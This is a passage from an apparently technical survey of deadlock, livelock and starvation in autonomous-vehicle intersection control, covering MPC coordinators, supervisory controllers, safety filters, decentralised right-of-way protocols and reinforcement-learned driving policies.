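| Second car, fuel | 10.9 ml | 9.7 ml | 9.7 ml |
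| Third car, fuel | 10.8 ml | 9.7 ml | 9.3 ml |

MPC cut fuel use by 10 to 14% but added up to 1.7 seconds of delay. Sharing plans made no difference to the second car, because the first kept a constant speed and was easy to predict. In separate tests, a car with priority braked suddenly, once on the same road as the next car in the order and once on a crossing road. The next car kept clear both times.

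The researchers describe their framework as free of gridlock, but Gregoire's liveness proof relies on the first car in the order accelerating whenever it can. Under MPC, that car does whatever minimizes the cost function, which may not be to accelerate. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved the MPC stable and say it needs a formal guarantee before anyone installs it in vehicles.

The gap in the proof is probably small. For a car with no one to wait for, accelerating very gently always gives a lower objective value than standing still, because the benefit grows in proportion to the acceleration while the effort penalty grows with its square. The first car in the order should therefore not remain at rest. A full proof would also have to show that this car keeps moving until it leaves the intersection, and that the same then holds for each car after it.

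### A supervisor that keeps a way out open

Altché, Qian and de La Fortelle (2017), in *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)*, leave the driving to people. Like Ahn and Del Vecchio's supervisor, their central supervisor overrides the drivers only when it has to. Every half-second, it receives the acceleration that each driver wants. If these accelerations would be unsafe, it finds the safe set closest to them by minimising

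Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> − *u*<sub>*i*,des</sub>)²,

where *u*<sub>*i*,des</sub> is the acceleration that driver *i* wants. The weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub> can give priority to, say, an ambulance.

The supervisor also chooses the order in which cars cross. For every pair of cars and every place where they could collide, a variable equals 1 if the first car goes ahead and 0 if the second does. The problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, because some variables must be whole numbers and the objective is quadratic. Since each ordering variable must be either 0 or 1, any solution gives a definite order, even when the cars approach symmetrically. In one simulation, two cars approached on each of the four roads. The four front cars were equally far from the centre, as were the four rear cars. The supervisor broke the tie and got all eight across.

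Each car has a no-stop region, the part of its path where it might have to give way to another car. To prevent deadlock, the car must stay above a minimum speed there. A slow car must also speed up in an acceleration region just before the no-stop region, so that it doesn't stop too close to reach the minimum speed in time. Cars can still wait further back, unlike in Ahn and Del Vecchio's model, where the minimum speed applied everywhere.

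Altché and colleagues prove that the problem is recursively feasible and that at every moment some solution lets all the cars present leave in finite time. They prove the second result by turning a solution with a cycle into one without a cycle.

1. Take any valid solution and draw its priority graph. If the graph has no cycle, the cars can cross one at a time in that order.
2. If it has a cycle and the cars in it never get through, they are all standing still. The minimum speed prevents them from standing in their no-stop regions, so they must all have stopped before them.
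3. Find a smallest set of arrows whose removal would break every cycle, and reverse those arrows. The new graph has no cycle.
4. None of the stopped cars has yet reached a place where the order matters, so reversing the arrows cannot cause a collision. The cars can now cross one at a time.

In the four-car example, this resolves the deadlock caused by an order in which every car waits at its stop line for another to go first. The circular deadlock with a car in each zone cannot arise, because it would require the cars to stop inside the intersection.

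The theorem shows that a way out exists, but the supervisor may not take it. Altché and colleagues point out that a driver may want to stop with no other car around, and the supervisor would not intervene. It also has no fairness rule, so heavy traffic on one road could keep a car on another waiting indefinitely. Its cost function measures only deviation from the drivers' wishes, so if two drivers each want to let the other go first, leaving them both stopped adds nothing to it.

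The simulations could not reveal this weakness, because the simulated drivers all tried to hold a set speed regardless of the traffic. The guarantee also holds only if cars can keep moving once inside. A full exit road or a breakdown in a conflict zone would prevent cars from maintaining the minimum speed.

A supervisor cannot plan infinitely far ahead, so the researchers also calculate a sufficient horizon:

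*T* ≥ *T*<sub>stop</sub> + *v*<sub>min</sub>/*a* + *d*/*v*<sub>min</sub> + *τ*.

The first term is the time that a line of cars needs to stop safely. The next two are the time to reach the minimum speed and the time to drive at that speed through the acceleration and no-stop regions, whose combined length is *d*. The horizon is then long enough for each car either to stop outside or to get past the last place where it might have to give way. Suppose two cars follow each other at up to 10 m/s, brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². With a minimum speed of 2 m/s, a *d* of 15 metres and half-second steps, the formula gives 3.5 + 1 + 7.5 + 0.5 = 12.5 seconds. On a desktop computer, the supervisor finished within its half-second step 90% of the time for up to about ten cars.

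### A proof that every car crosses

The controller in *Optimal Coordination of Automated Vehicles at Intersections* has a stronger guarantee of progress. A coordinator gives each car a time slot in which it has the intersection to itself, and each car's MPC optimizes how the car enters and leaves within that slot. The coordinator and the MPCs can both replan as the cars approach.

Hult and colleagues prove that if a feasible schedule exists at the start, one exists at every later step. They also prove that every car eventually passes the intersection and reaches its target speed, which rules out a permanent standstill.

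The proof uses a quantity that combines the remaining cost with each car's distance from its exit. It is zero only when every car is past the intersection and at its target speed. After one step, the rest of the old plan is still available, and its cost is lower than the whole plan's because it no longer includes the first step. The new plan's cost is no higher than that, so the quantity keeps falling. If the cars stood still for ever, it would stop falling, which is a contradiction. This also rules out repeatedly postponing a crossing by 3.8 seconds.

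For this to work, the cost function has to penalise any departure from the target speed and include a suitable terminal cost for whatever remains to be done when the plan ends. The earlier example with *r* = 20 had no terminal cost, so the controller could leave a car stopped without accounting for the acceleration it would eventually need.

The theorem covers a fixed group of cooperating vehicles that move exactly as the model predicts. Real cars deviate from the model, and near the intersection even a small error can make a slot impossible to meet. Hult and colleagues therefore allow a car to miss its slot but penalize this heavily, so that the controller always has a solution and keeps the largest overrun as small as possible. Collision avoidance then depends on a safety margin larger than the worst overrun.

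Researchers tested the controller with three Volvo cars on a track near Gothenburg, in over 75 runs at 30 to 90 kilometres per hour. Each run started with the cars on course for a collision. To reduce the risk, the faster runs used parallel lanes, with a marked stretch of road representing the intersection. In the 450 entries and exits checked, the cars kept to their slots in 255, missed the boundary by less than a metre in 181, and missed it by more in 14. In one run the driver of the first car braked for two seconds, and the coordinator adjusted all three slots.

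These tests are good evidence that MPC can coordinate real cars, but weak evidence about deadlock, because they involved only three cars, whose crossing order was fixed in advance. When the researchers let the order change in a simulation of the braking incident, the second car went ahead of the first.

In *Optimization-based Coordination of Connected, Automated Vehicles at Intersections*, Hult, Zanon and colleagues (2019) choose an approximate crossing order with a mixed-integer program and then optimise the cars' speeds for that order. To handle continuous traffic, they assume that each new car can stop before the intersection and avoid the car in front. If the controller cannot find a workable new order, it keeps the old one and puts the new car last. This is always possible, so the system provably remains safe as cars come and go. The researchers leave the corresponding proof of stability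 to later work.

Without that proof, starvation remains possible. The controller minimises the total cost of all the cars, so it can put newcomers ahead of a car that is already waiting. With the speed cost above, a stationary car adds 64 per second to the total whether it has just stopped or has waited for five minutes. An MPC controller would need something like the batch policy's locking rule to prevent this.

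### Safety filters and groups of robots

Robotics researchers have studied the same conflict between safety and progress in simpler controllers called safety filters. A filter takes the command that a robot wants to follow and changes it as little as possible to avoid a collision. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse filters based on control barrier functions, which measure how far the robots are from danger. For two robots a distance *d* apart that must stay at least *D* apart, the function is

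*h* = *d*² − *D*².

The filter lets *h* shrink only at a rate proportional to its present value, d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*, and divides the responsibility equally between the robots. If they meet head-on, each may approach at no more than

*γ*(*d*² − *D*²) / 4*d*.

With *D* = 1 metre and *γ* = 1 per second, this is 0.375 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart, 0.048 when they are 1.1 metres apart, and zero at 1 metre. The robots slow to a halt at the minimum distance, each still directed toward a goal behind the other.

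Grover and colleagues prove that two robots in this position always deadlock if each one's goal lies beyond the other robot on the line through both, however aggressively either one heads for its goal. In larger groups, a robot stops when the pull towards its goal balances the push from its neighbours. They also reproduced a deadlock with three real robots, which stayed stuck until someone intervened. Their earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), found that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as the number of robots grows.

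On open ground, a small disturbance can push the robots off the line and let them pass, although the deadlock may return. Cars on fixed paths cannot move aside, and they can deadlock even when their positions are not symmetrical. Suppose two cars are 10 and 11 metres from the point where their paths cross at right angles. Both want to drive at 8 metres per second, and the filter keeps their centres at least 6 metres apart, with *γ* = 1 per second as before. The filter initially limits them to 4.6 and 4.2 metres per second, then slows both until they stop 2.7 and 5.3 metres from the crossing point. They are then 6 metres apart, and neither can move forward without reducing that distance. In this example, the first car would have needed a head start of about 1.7 metres to get through.

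The cars deadlock because they share responsibility equally, which lets both creep forward until neither has room. A fixed passing order would prevent this, as it does for the two round vehicles described earlier.

The explanation of the deadlock therefore applies to cars, but many of the remedies do not. Grover and colleagues developed a decentralised method for getting robots out of a deadlock, proved it correct, and tested it on two and three robots, which could move in any direction. In *Homotopy-aware Multi-agent Navigation via Distributed Model Predictive Control*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) reduce deadlocks in long, narrow corridors by having robots choose different routes around the obstacles. A car in its lane cannot move aside, although MPC can steer it along a rescue path if another method finds one.

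*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* describes a method by Groot and colleagues that finds several paths passing the obstacles on different sides, runs a separate MPC for each path and picks the result with the lowest objective value. This idea transfers to an intersection, where the alternatives are different passing orders. It would avoid local minima because each MPC would start with its order already chosen, but the number of orders grows so fast with the number of vehicles that a controller could try only a few.

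The survey also describes cost functions that make robots more assertive without making them less safe. These may help a robot moving among people, who can give way. But two cars running the same software would both become more assertive, so they would still need a rule to decide which goes first.

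## Right-of-way rules without a central manager

Without an intersection manager, a rule about who goes first works only if every car applies it and gets the same answer. Two cars can apply the same rule and get different answers because each has its own sensors, clock and view of the crossing. The main attraction of unmanaged control is its lower cost. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed it for self-driving cars in *Replacing the Stop Sign* because the infrastructure for their managed system was too expensive for some intersections.

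### Why identical cars get stuck

In many countries, a driver at a crossing without signs gives way to traffic from the right. If all the cars are going straight, this rule settles the order for up to three cars but not for four. When one car arrives from each direction, the northbound car gives way to the westbound car, the westbound to the southbound, the southbound to the eastbound, and the eastbound to the northbound. The wait-for graph is the same cycle as in the original four-car example, although here the intersection is empty. Without the eastbound car, the southbound car would have nobody on its right and could leave first.

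If all four cars run the same program, no fixed rule based only on what each car senses relative to itself can break this ring. The scene looks the same from all four sides, so the programs produce the same output, and either every car goes or every car waits. To break the tie, the cars need something that differs between them, such as an identity number or a compass direction. Otherwise they have to choose at random, which takes an unpredictable number of attempts.

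### When cars vote

Cars can also ask one another for permission. In the protocol by Casimiro and colleagues, a car that wants to cross ahead of others must get permission from every car whose right of way it might violate. Each car can give permission to only one other car at a time.

A vote like this can deadlock even when the road is clear. Suppose a northbound car going straight and a southbound car turning left are waiting on a side road, and each needs permission from both an eastbound and a westbound car on the main road. The eastbound car gives permission to the northbound car, and the westbound car gives permission to the southbound car. Each side-road car now holds one permission and waits for the second, which is hold and wait with permissions in place of road space. Meanwhile, the main-road cars keep yielding to side-road cars that never enter the intersection.

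The protocol prevents this by making cars give up incomplete sets of permissions. If a car receives a refusal, or has not received every reply within twice the longest message delay, it releases all its permissions and requests them again later. If a car receives a request while its own is pending, the earlier request takes precedence, and if the times are equal, the car with the lower identity number goes first. Each request carries the time of the car's first attempt, so a car should not lose its place by trying again.

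The two side-road cars could still keep asking at the same moment and splitting the permissions the same way, which would be a livelock. The tie-break may not help, because a main-road car with no request of its own gives permission to whichever request arrives first. The proof of progress rules this out by assuming that messages arrive on time and that each direction repeatedly gets a long enough period with no car left to ask, so it guarantees little to a side road when the main road is always busy. The design also still has a central component, a cloud service that tells each car which others to ask.

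### Sharing intentions and counting tokens

The protocol in *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) also relies on messages. As mentioned at the start of the report, it is safe in all traffic but live only in sparse traffic. *Rules of the Road* divides the roads into grid squares and time into steps, and assumes that every intersection has traffic lights, so the cars negotiate only over lane changes. The protocol still shows how cars can break ties without a manager, and its liveness condition concerns rings that traffic lights do not prevent.

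The researchers call the interaction a quasi-simultaneous game because the cars each act once per time step, but in a set order.

1. Among cars travelling the same way on the same road, the one further ahead has precedence. Cars that are level have equal precedence, and cars on different roads are not comparable.
2. Each car chooses an intended action by checking its options against ten ranked rules, which put safety and traffic law above progress.
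3. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any nearby car, level with it or behind it, whose intended action conflicts with its own. The car with the most tokens wins, and the identity number decides if the counts are equal. A car gains a token in each step in which it makes no forward progress and returns to zero when it does.
4. The losers have to continue straight ahead or brake as hard as they can. Even the winner may change lanes only if the move is safe.

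The order of precedence cannot contain a cycle, because a cycle would put some car ahead of itself. The tokens keep a car from losing indefinitely, as the rising cost does in the batch policy, because a car that keeps losing eventually has more tokens than its rivals.

A car may act only if it and the cars around it could still brake to a stop afterwards without colliding. Like Gregoire's brake-safe rule, this prevents collisions even on a full road, provided that all the cars can brake safely at the start.

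Progress needs free road as well, because a full loop of streets can gridlock. Cai and colleagues therefore guarantee that every car reaches its destination only in sparse traffic, which they define as

*N* < *M* − 1.

Here *N* is the number of cars in the whole network, and *M* is the number of grid squares in the smallest loop that cars can legally drive round, excluding squares inside intersections. If the smallest loop has 20 such squares, the network can hold at most 18 cars. A city with a hundred such blocks would have the same limit, leaving its roads almost empty. The researchers acknowledge that the condition is conservative, because it accounts for the worst possible combination of positions and destinations. Roszkowska and Reveliotis's limit for factory vehicles grows with the network, but their method needs a supervisor.

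The liveness proof starts with the cars nearest their destinations and works back along the roads that feed into theirs. It assumes sparse traffic, error-free messages, at most two lanes in each direction, and red lights long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.

The researchers ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the sparse limit allows. No cars collided or deadlocked. By the end, an average of 77% of cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a map of small city blocks and 43% on one of large blocks. New cars kept entering, so the unfinished journeys are not evidence of deadlock, but the runs were too short to strongly support the claim that every car arrives.

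### Crossing with sensors alone

Soltani and colleagues' method uses neither messages nor traffic lights. Each car measures the positions and speeds of the cars around it and infers their routes from their lanes, because each lane allows only one movement. At every time step, each car builds a resource acquisition graph, with a node for each car and each conflict zone and an arrow from each car to every zone it needs. Only cars close to the intersection can claim zones, but the graph also records which zones the cars further back need.

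When several cars need the same zone, the one with the highest priority gets it. For a moving car that has not yet reached the intersection, the priority is

*p* = *v* / *S*,

where *v* is its speed and *S* is its distance from the entry line. This is the inverse of the time it needs to get there. A car 20 metres away at 10 metres per second has a priority of 0.5, and one 12 metres away at 4 metres per second has a priority of 0.33, so the car further away goes first. For a car that has almost stopped, the formula uses a small fixed speed instead of *v*. A car past the entry line has infinite priority.

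Each car then compares when it would enter each zone on its path with when higher-priority cars will have left that zone. In the simulations, the gap had to be at least one second. If the gap is long enough at every zone, the car accelerates. Otherwise it brakes to stop at the entry line, where it blocks no zone. The priority order tends to stay stable because accelerating raises a car's priority and braking lowers it.

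If two cars have equal priority, each decides at random whether to treat itself as first. Neither can see the other's choice, but once one accelerates and the other brakes, the difference in speed breaks the tie. The probability that two cars are still tied after *k* steps is 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>, or about one in a thousand after ten steps. If a tie persists, priority goes to the car that reached an earlier line first. As with other first-come, first-served rules, measurement errors can make this fallback fail when the cars arrive almost together.

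### What the deadlock proof leaves out

Soltani and colleagues prove by contradiction that the algorithm prevents deadlock. Suppose some cars are waiting for one another in a ring. If no two cars have equal priority, one car in the ring has the highest priority. The rule gives that car all the zones it needs, so it is not waiting, and the ring cannot exist.

The argument assumes that all the cars calculate the same order and that the order has no ties. But every car inside the intersection has infinite priority, so if the original four-car ring formed there, no car would outrank the others. This should not normally happen, because cars enter only when their whole path is available, but a positioning error could cause it.

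The proof also ignores cars queueing in the same lane. Suppose three cars are close enough to claim zones.

| Car | Distance from the line | Speed | Priority | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front northbound | 10 m | 2 m/s | 0.20 | Westbound |
| Westbound | 20 m | 5 m/s | 0.25 | Rear northbound |
| Rear northbound | 30 m | 9 m/s | 0.30 | Front northbound |

The rear car has the highest priority but cannot pass the front car. The front car is waiting for the westbound car, which is waiting for the rear car, so the three form a ring. This kind of blockage occurs when a car gets permission before the car ahead of it. Here it should be brief, because the rear car has to slow down and its priority will soon fall below the westbound car's.

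Starvation is a separate risk. If the small fixed speed is 0.1 metres per second, a car stopped half a metre from the line has a priority of 0.2, so any moving car less than five seconds away outranks it. The algorithm includes a tolerance rule to help cars that have waited too long. It takes effect when the time *w* since a car entered the detection area satisfies

*w* > *T*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sup>*β*</sup>,

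where *T*<sub>0</sub> and *β* are constants. With *T*<sub>0</sub> = 10 seconds and *β* = 0.5, this happens after about 13.7 seconds. With *β* = 1, it never happens. The rule also stops applying once the car is close enough to claim zones, so it does not guarantee that a car waiting at the line will get through.

### Delays and measurement errors

The researchers simulated a four-way intersection with eight lanes for through and left-turning traffic. They then repeated the runs, adding random errors to the cars' measurements with standard deviations of 1 metre for position and 0.5 metres per second for speed.

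| Peak traffic (vehicles per hour) | Average delay, accurate sensors | Average delay, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 4,800 | 4.1 s | 8.1 s |
| 7,200 | 180.7 s | 193.6 s |

At 3,600 vehicles per hour, a first-come, first-served rule gave an average delay of 23.7 seconds. The algorithm's maximum throughput was 6,840 vehicles per hour, compared with 6,680 for a traffic light that adapts to queues. The heaviest traffic exceeded both figures, so most of the delay at that level came from queues that could not clear, and measurement errors made little difference.

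No collisions occurred in the runs with errors. The paper does not count deadlocks separately, but a permanent deadlock in the lightest traffic would have raised the average delay far above a second. Errors that change at each step also do little harm to liveness, because two cars that misjudge their order will probably soon get it right. A steady bias in one car's sensors could be worse, since that car might rank itself wrongly at every step. The tests used random noise, so they provide little evidence about that case.

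### Opinions that settle on go or yield

A more recent proposal returns to messages but still has no manager. Varma, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*, give each car an "opinion" *z* between 0 (yield) and 1 (go), starting at 0.5. A signed network is a graph whose links can be positive or negative. Two such networks determine how the cars influence one another:

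- The conflict network has a link of −1 between cars whose paths cross or merge, and +1 between cars whose paths do not.
- The belief network records +1 for a neighbour that has committed to going, −1 for one that has committed to yielding, and 0 for one that is undecided.

If a conflicting car commits to going, this pushes *z* towards 0. If it commits to yielding, this pushes *z* towards 1. Committed cars on non-conflicting paths have a weaker influence, which encourages cars that can cross together to do so. The opinion changes according to

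0.1 d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + ½(1 + tanh(*uI*)),

where *I* combines these influences with the car's present leaning, and *u* controls how strongly the car responds. Undecided neighbours have no influence. If nobody has committed and *z* = 0.5, then *I* = 0 and the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Two identical cars would therefore both stay neutral, so the opinions do not break a perfect tie.

The opinions only adjust the cars' speeds before they commit to going. A separate check determines whether each car goes or yields. When a car comes within 5 metres of the centre, it broadcasts its arrival time and calculates the period in which it could cross. If that period overlaps by 0.6 seconds or more with that of a crossing car that has already committed, it yields until that car has left. Otherwise, it commits too. Merging cars use a similar check. Earlier arrivals have priority, but the paper gives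 no rule for equal arrival times.

This check should prevent the commitments from forming a ring, because a car that has committed to going does not wait for any other. But yielding cars also have to stop clear of the others' paths. A car that reached the 5-metre boundary at 7 m/s and braked at the model's limit of 5 m/s² would need 4.9 metres to stop and would end up almost at the centre. It therefore has to slow down before it commits.

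Varma and colleagues do not prove that the opinions converge or that every car crosses. They cite earlier theory in which stable commitments emerge on balanced networks, where the cars split into two groups and conflict only with cars in the other group. Three cars that all conflict with one another cannot be split this way, and in one of the paper's scenarios all four cars conflict. The model also combines the influences differently from the earlier theory, so the earlier results do not automatically apply.

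The evidence comes from simulations of all 81 combinations of left turns, right turns and straight paths for four cars. The researchers report that the cars crossed without colliding, and they give exit times for three scenarios.

| Scenario | Last car out, first come, first served | Last car out, opinion method |
|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 22.20 s | 22.25 s |
| Mixed routes | 17.09 s | 17.20 s |
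| Mixed routes, one car starting 1 m closer | 17.09 s | 12.50 s |

According to the abstract, cars exited earlier than under first come, first served in every scenario with a real conflict, but the method was slightly slower in two of these three scenarios. In the third, the extra metre let one car use a gap while another was yielding. Each run involved only four cars, so the simulations could not show whether a car could be left waiting indefinitely in continuous traffic.

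### One car that does not follow the rules

The three methods differ in the information each car needs about the others, but all assume that every car follows the same rules.

| | Cai and colleagues | Soltani and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Intentions, token counts and identity numbers | None | Routes, positions, opinions, commitments and arrival times |
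| Tie-breaking | Most tokens, then identity number | Random choice, then earliest arrival | Earliest arrival, with no rule for equal times |
| Other assumptions | Traffic lights and error-free messages | Fixed lanes and consistent measurements | Truthful messages and exact path-following |
| Guarantee | Safety, and liveness in sparse traffic | No deadlock if priorities are strict and shared | None proved |

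None of these papers tested a car that breaks the rules, but the rules themselves suggest what would happen.

Under Cai and colleagues' protocol, a car that brakes hard for no reason should not cause a collision, because the cars behind have kept enough room to stop. A car that runs a red light, or changes lanes without winning its conflict, could leave others without enough room to stop. A car that stops for good can block those behind it, and one that exaggerates its token count could win every conflict and keep its neighbours waiting indefinitely. The journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), presents the rules as a behavioural contract that makes it possible to assign blame, which might discourage cheating but would not free a blocked car.

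Soltani and colleagues' method copes better with a car that goes out of turn than with one that doesn't go when it has priority. Once a car crosses the entry line, it has infinite priority, so the others give way if they still have room to stop. But if a car stops right at the line and stays there, it has priority over the other stopped cars, and those whose paths cross its own could wait indefinitely beside an empty intersection. The researchers suggest that self-driving cars could yield to vehicles that break the rules and treat human drivers on a first-come, first-served basis, but they leave both ideas to future work.

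With the opinion method, a car that commits to going and then breaks down would block every conflicting car that has yielded to it, because those cars wait until it has left. A car that sends no messages is more dangerous, because the check covers only announced commitments, so another car could commit to going and drive into the silent car's path.

Casimiro and colleagues simulated malicious driving, lost messages and noisy sensors. They combined their protocol with a separate risk estimator, which triggers emergency braking when it estimates the risk to be above 75%. Their preliminary results show fewer dangerous situations and collisions, but emergency braking does not help a car waiting for permission that never comes.

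## Learned controllers

The controllers described so far follow rules that people wrote. A learned controller instead acquires its behaviour through training, usually in simulation. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what a car senses to an action, such as a change in speed. In recent designs the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the thousands or millions of numerical weights that determine its output.

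Researchers train policies in three main ways, which they often combine. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy an expert driver. In reinforcement learning, it tries different actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a higher total reward. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the cars, so each car learns among others that are also learning.

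None of these learned controllers rules out deadlock. Whether the cars get stuck depends largely on the reward and the situations covered in training.

### When waiting pays better than going

Suppose cars A and B, whose paths cross, have stopped at an otherwise empty intersection. Each car's reward is +10 for crossing, −1,000 for a collision and −0.1 for each second of waiting, and each training run ends after 30 seconds. Each car either goes at once or waits for the other to go first. If one goes while the other waits, there is a 2% chance that the waiting car moves too and they collide. The table gives the expected rewards, with car A's first.

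| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −1,000, −1,000 | −10.2, −10.6 |
| **Car A waits** | −10.6, −10.2 | −3, −3 |

A car that goes while the other waits has a 98% chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected reward is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2. The waiting car gets slightly less because it crosses about four seconds later. If both wait until the run ends, each loses only 3. Waiting is the better choice whatever the other car does, so training will tend to produce two cars that never move.

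In general, going beats a standstill only if

*D* > *εC* − (1 − *ε*)*R*,

where *D* is the total cost of waiting, *C* is the collision penalty, *R* is the reward for crossing and *ε* is the chance of a collision when only one car means to go. Here the right-hand side is 10.2. Raising the cost of delay to 1 per second makes *D* = 30 and ends the standstill. Cutting the collision penalty to 100 would also end it, but could make the policy more willing to take risks.

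Making the other car more predictable avoids that trade-off. With no risk of collision, going alone would earn a reward of 10. But early in training, the other car acts partly at random, so the risk is far above 2%. A policy that learns to wait at that stage gets little experience of going successfully.

Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, warn that rare, very large collision penalties often lead to overly conservative driving. One part of their reward ranks eight traffic movements by waiting time. If rank 8 is the longest wait, full acceleration earns that car 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points before weighting, while the car with the shortest wait loses 3.5 for doing the same. This resembles the batch policy's preference for cars that have waited longest, but the trained policy may not follow the incentive.

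Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026), in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, penalize delay heavily. Each car gets +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other one-second step, with a limit of 50 steps. A car that waits for the whole run scores −250, which is still better than crashing, and one that crosses on its eighth step scores 50 − 7 × 5 = 15. If future rewards count as much as immediate ones, going is better than waiting for the whole run unless the chance of a collision is above about 84%.

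### Policies that drive the cars directly

In the simplest design, the policy controls each car's speed, and sometimes its steering, with no separate rule about who goes first.

Driving models trained only by imitation can be hesitant. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a model called DrivoR as the vehicle ahead slows to a stop. The version trained by imitation gives way and often gets stuck, while the one trained with self-play slows down and then drives round the vehicle. The paper attributes this to the imitation data, which rarely includes the moments before such a stop. The example involves passing a stopped car rather than crossing an intersection. The self-play version also scored 14.6 points higher on a driving benchmark.

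The largest self-play experiment is Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025). Its cars drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. The reward included a small penalty for each time step, but the researchers switched it off while a car was stationary to make cars more willing to wait. This could have encouraged standstills, but another term rewarded forward progress, which they found helped cars avoid gridlock. They also varied the reward from car to car, so some drove cautiously and others aggressively. This probably helped to break ties, since two cars that met would rarely have had identical incentives.

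The trained cars averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but only collisions and cars leaving the road counted as incidents, so the figure doesn't measure standstills. A test with road closures is better evidence of progress. Three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights. Early in training only the cars turning right got through, but by the end all the cars reliably did. In tests on CARLA, the driving simulator used in the *STCLocker* experiments, gridlock still accounted for 33% of the policy's recorded infractions. The researchers attribute this to the other vehicles, which CARLA controlled.

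Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each car earns 0.25 points per waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so waiting 30 seconds postpones about 1.5 points. At the highest setting, the penalty for a collision at 5 metres per second is also 1.5 points, and the car loses everything it could have earned afterwards.

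The cars became blocked in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In some cases, a car tried to pass the vehicle in front while another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and neither did anything to resolve the situation. In others, the car stopped partway through a tight turn even though it had room to finish. The better of the two networks completed an average of 67 to 84% of its routes, depending on the benchmark, compared with 97 to 99% for Gigaflow.

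The cars did better with copies of themselves. In 63 tests, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road, timed to collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, and in every test one yielded to the other. The car on the main road had the right of way but yielded in 59% of the tests. Hiding the side road's stop line from the cars changed which car yielded in only one test.

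The cars had learned a convention that worked among themselves but did not match the traffic rules. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "alien" and incompatible with people. A human driver on the side road would expect to wait, so if the self-driving car on the main road also gave way, both would stop. Cars trained separately by two companies could have the same problem.

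Several other studies report high completion rates. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) used thousands of scenes recorded by Waymo. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the resulting cars reached their goals more than 99% of the time, so fewer than 1% can have got stuck. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a roadside computer run the policy for three connected cars and reported failure rates below 0.03%.

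*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a simulated network of 14 intersections in Colorado Springs, where cars with learned controllers regulated traffic at some intersections and signals regulated it at the others. When 60% of the vehicles had learned controllers and eight intersections had no signals, the average wait was 5.2 seconds. When only four or six intersections had no signals, average waits were close to or slightly above those with signals everywhere. Averages this low make widespread deadlock unlikely, but a few cars could still have waited a long time.

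Lifshits and colleagues' system, MAPS, combines central and local control. A "master" network receives every car's position and velocity and broadcasts four numbers. Each car's network receives those numbers and that car's position and velocity, but not those of the other cars, and outputs a decision to speed up or slow down. The master's reward at each step is the lowest reward of any car still crossing, so leaving one car behind does not raise this reward.

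The researchers compared MAPS with two other learned controllers in 100 simulated runs. Each run had three cars with learned controllers and two that kept a constant speed. A run counted as a success only if every car crossed within 50 steps without a collision.

| Controller | Successful runs | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 100% | 7.8 |
| QMIXwD | 69% | 13.2 |
| VN-MADDPG | 65% | 12.7 |

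MAPS had no timeouts, but 100 clean runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The runs also came from the same 72 configurations used in training. With five learned cars, the success rate fell to 94%, and all six failures were collisions.

None of these studies proves that every car will cross. The cars' behavior depends on the network's weights, and good results in the tested scenes do not show what will happen in others. The steered search described earlier found many deadlocks in Roach, another learned driver, and random tests would probably have missed them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports a shortage of standard test scenarios in which robots can deadlock. Such scenarios would also make it easier to compare learned drivers at intersections.

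### Policies that choose only the order

A learned policy can also be limited to choosing which waiting car to serve next, while a reservation system determines when each car can cross safely. *Development of a Signal-Free Intersection Control System for CAVs* (2023) describes an early system that combined reinforcement learning with reservations for small squares of the intersection. In simulation, it reduced delay by 50% in moderate traffic and 23% in the heaviest traffic, compared with another signal-free system. The job-shop scheduler by Huang, Lin and colleagues also uses reinforcement learning to find good crossing orders.

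In this design, freedom from deadlock can be proved from the rules of the reservation system, so the proof holds whatever the network's weights are. If the policy picks one car at a time from the fronts of the lanes, and the manager fits that car around the reservations it has already granted, no ring of cars waiting for one another can form, for the same reason as in DICA. A badly trained policy could still choose an order that slows traffic.

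The policy could instead decide which car goes first at each conflict zone. The manager would remove any option that would complete a cycle, a technique called action masking. In the four-car example, this excludes only two of the 16 schedules. Sometimes both options would complete a cycle, so the manager also needs a fallback, such as Lin and colleagues' method of grouping cars by arrival time.

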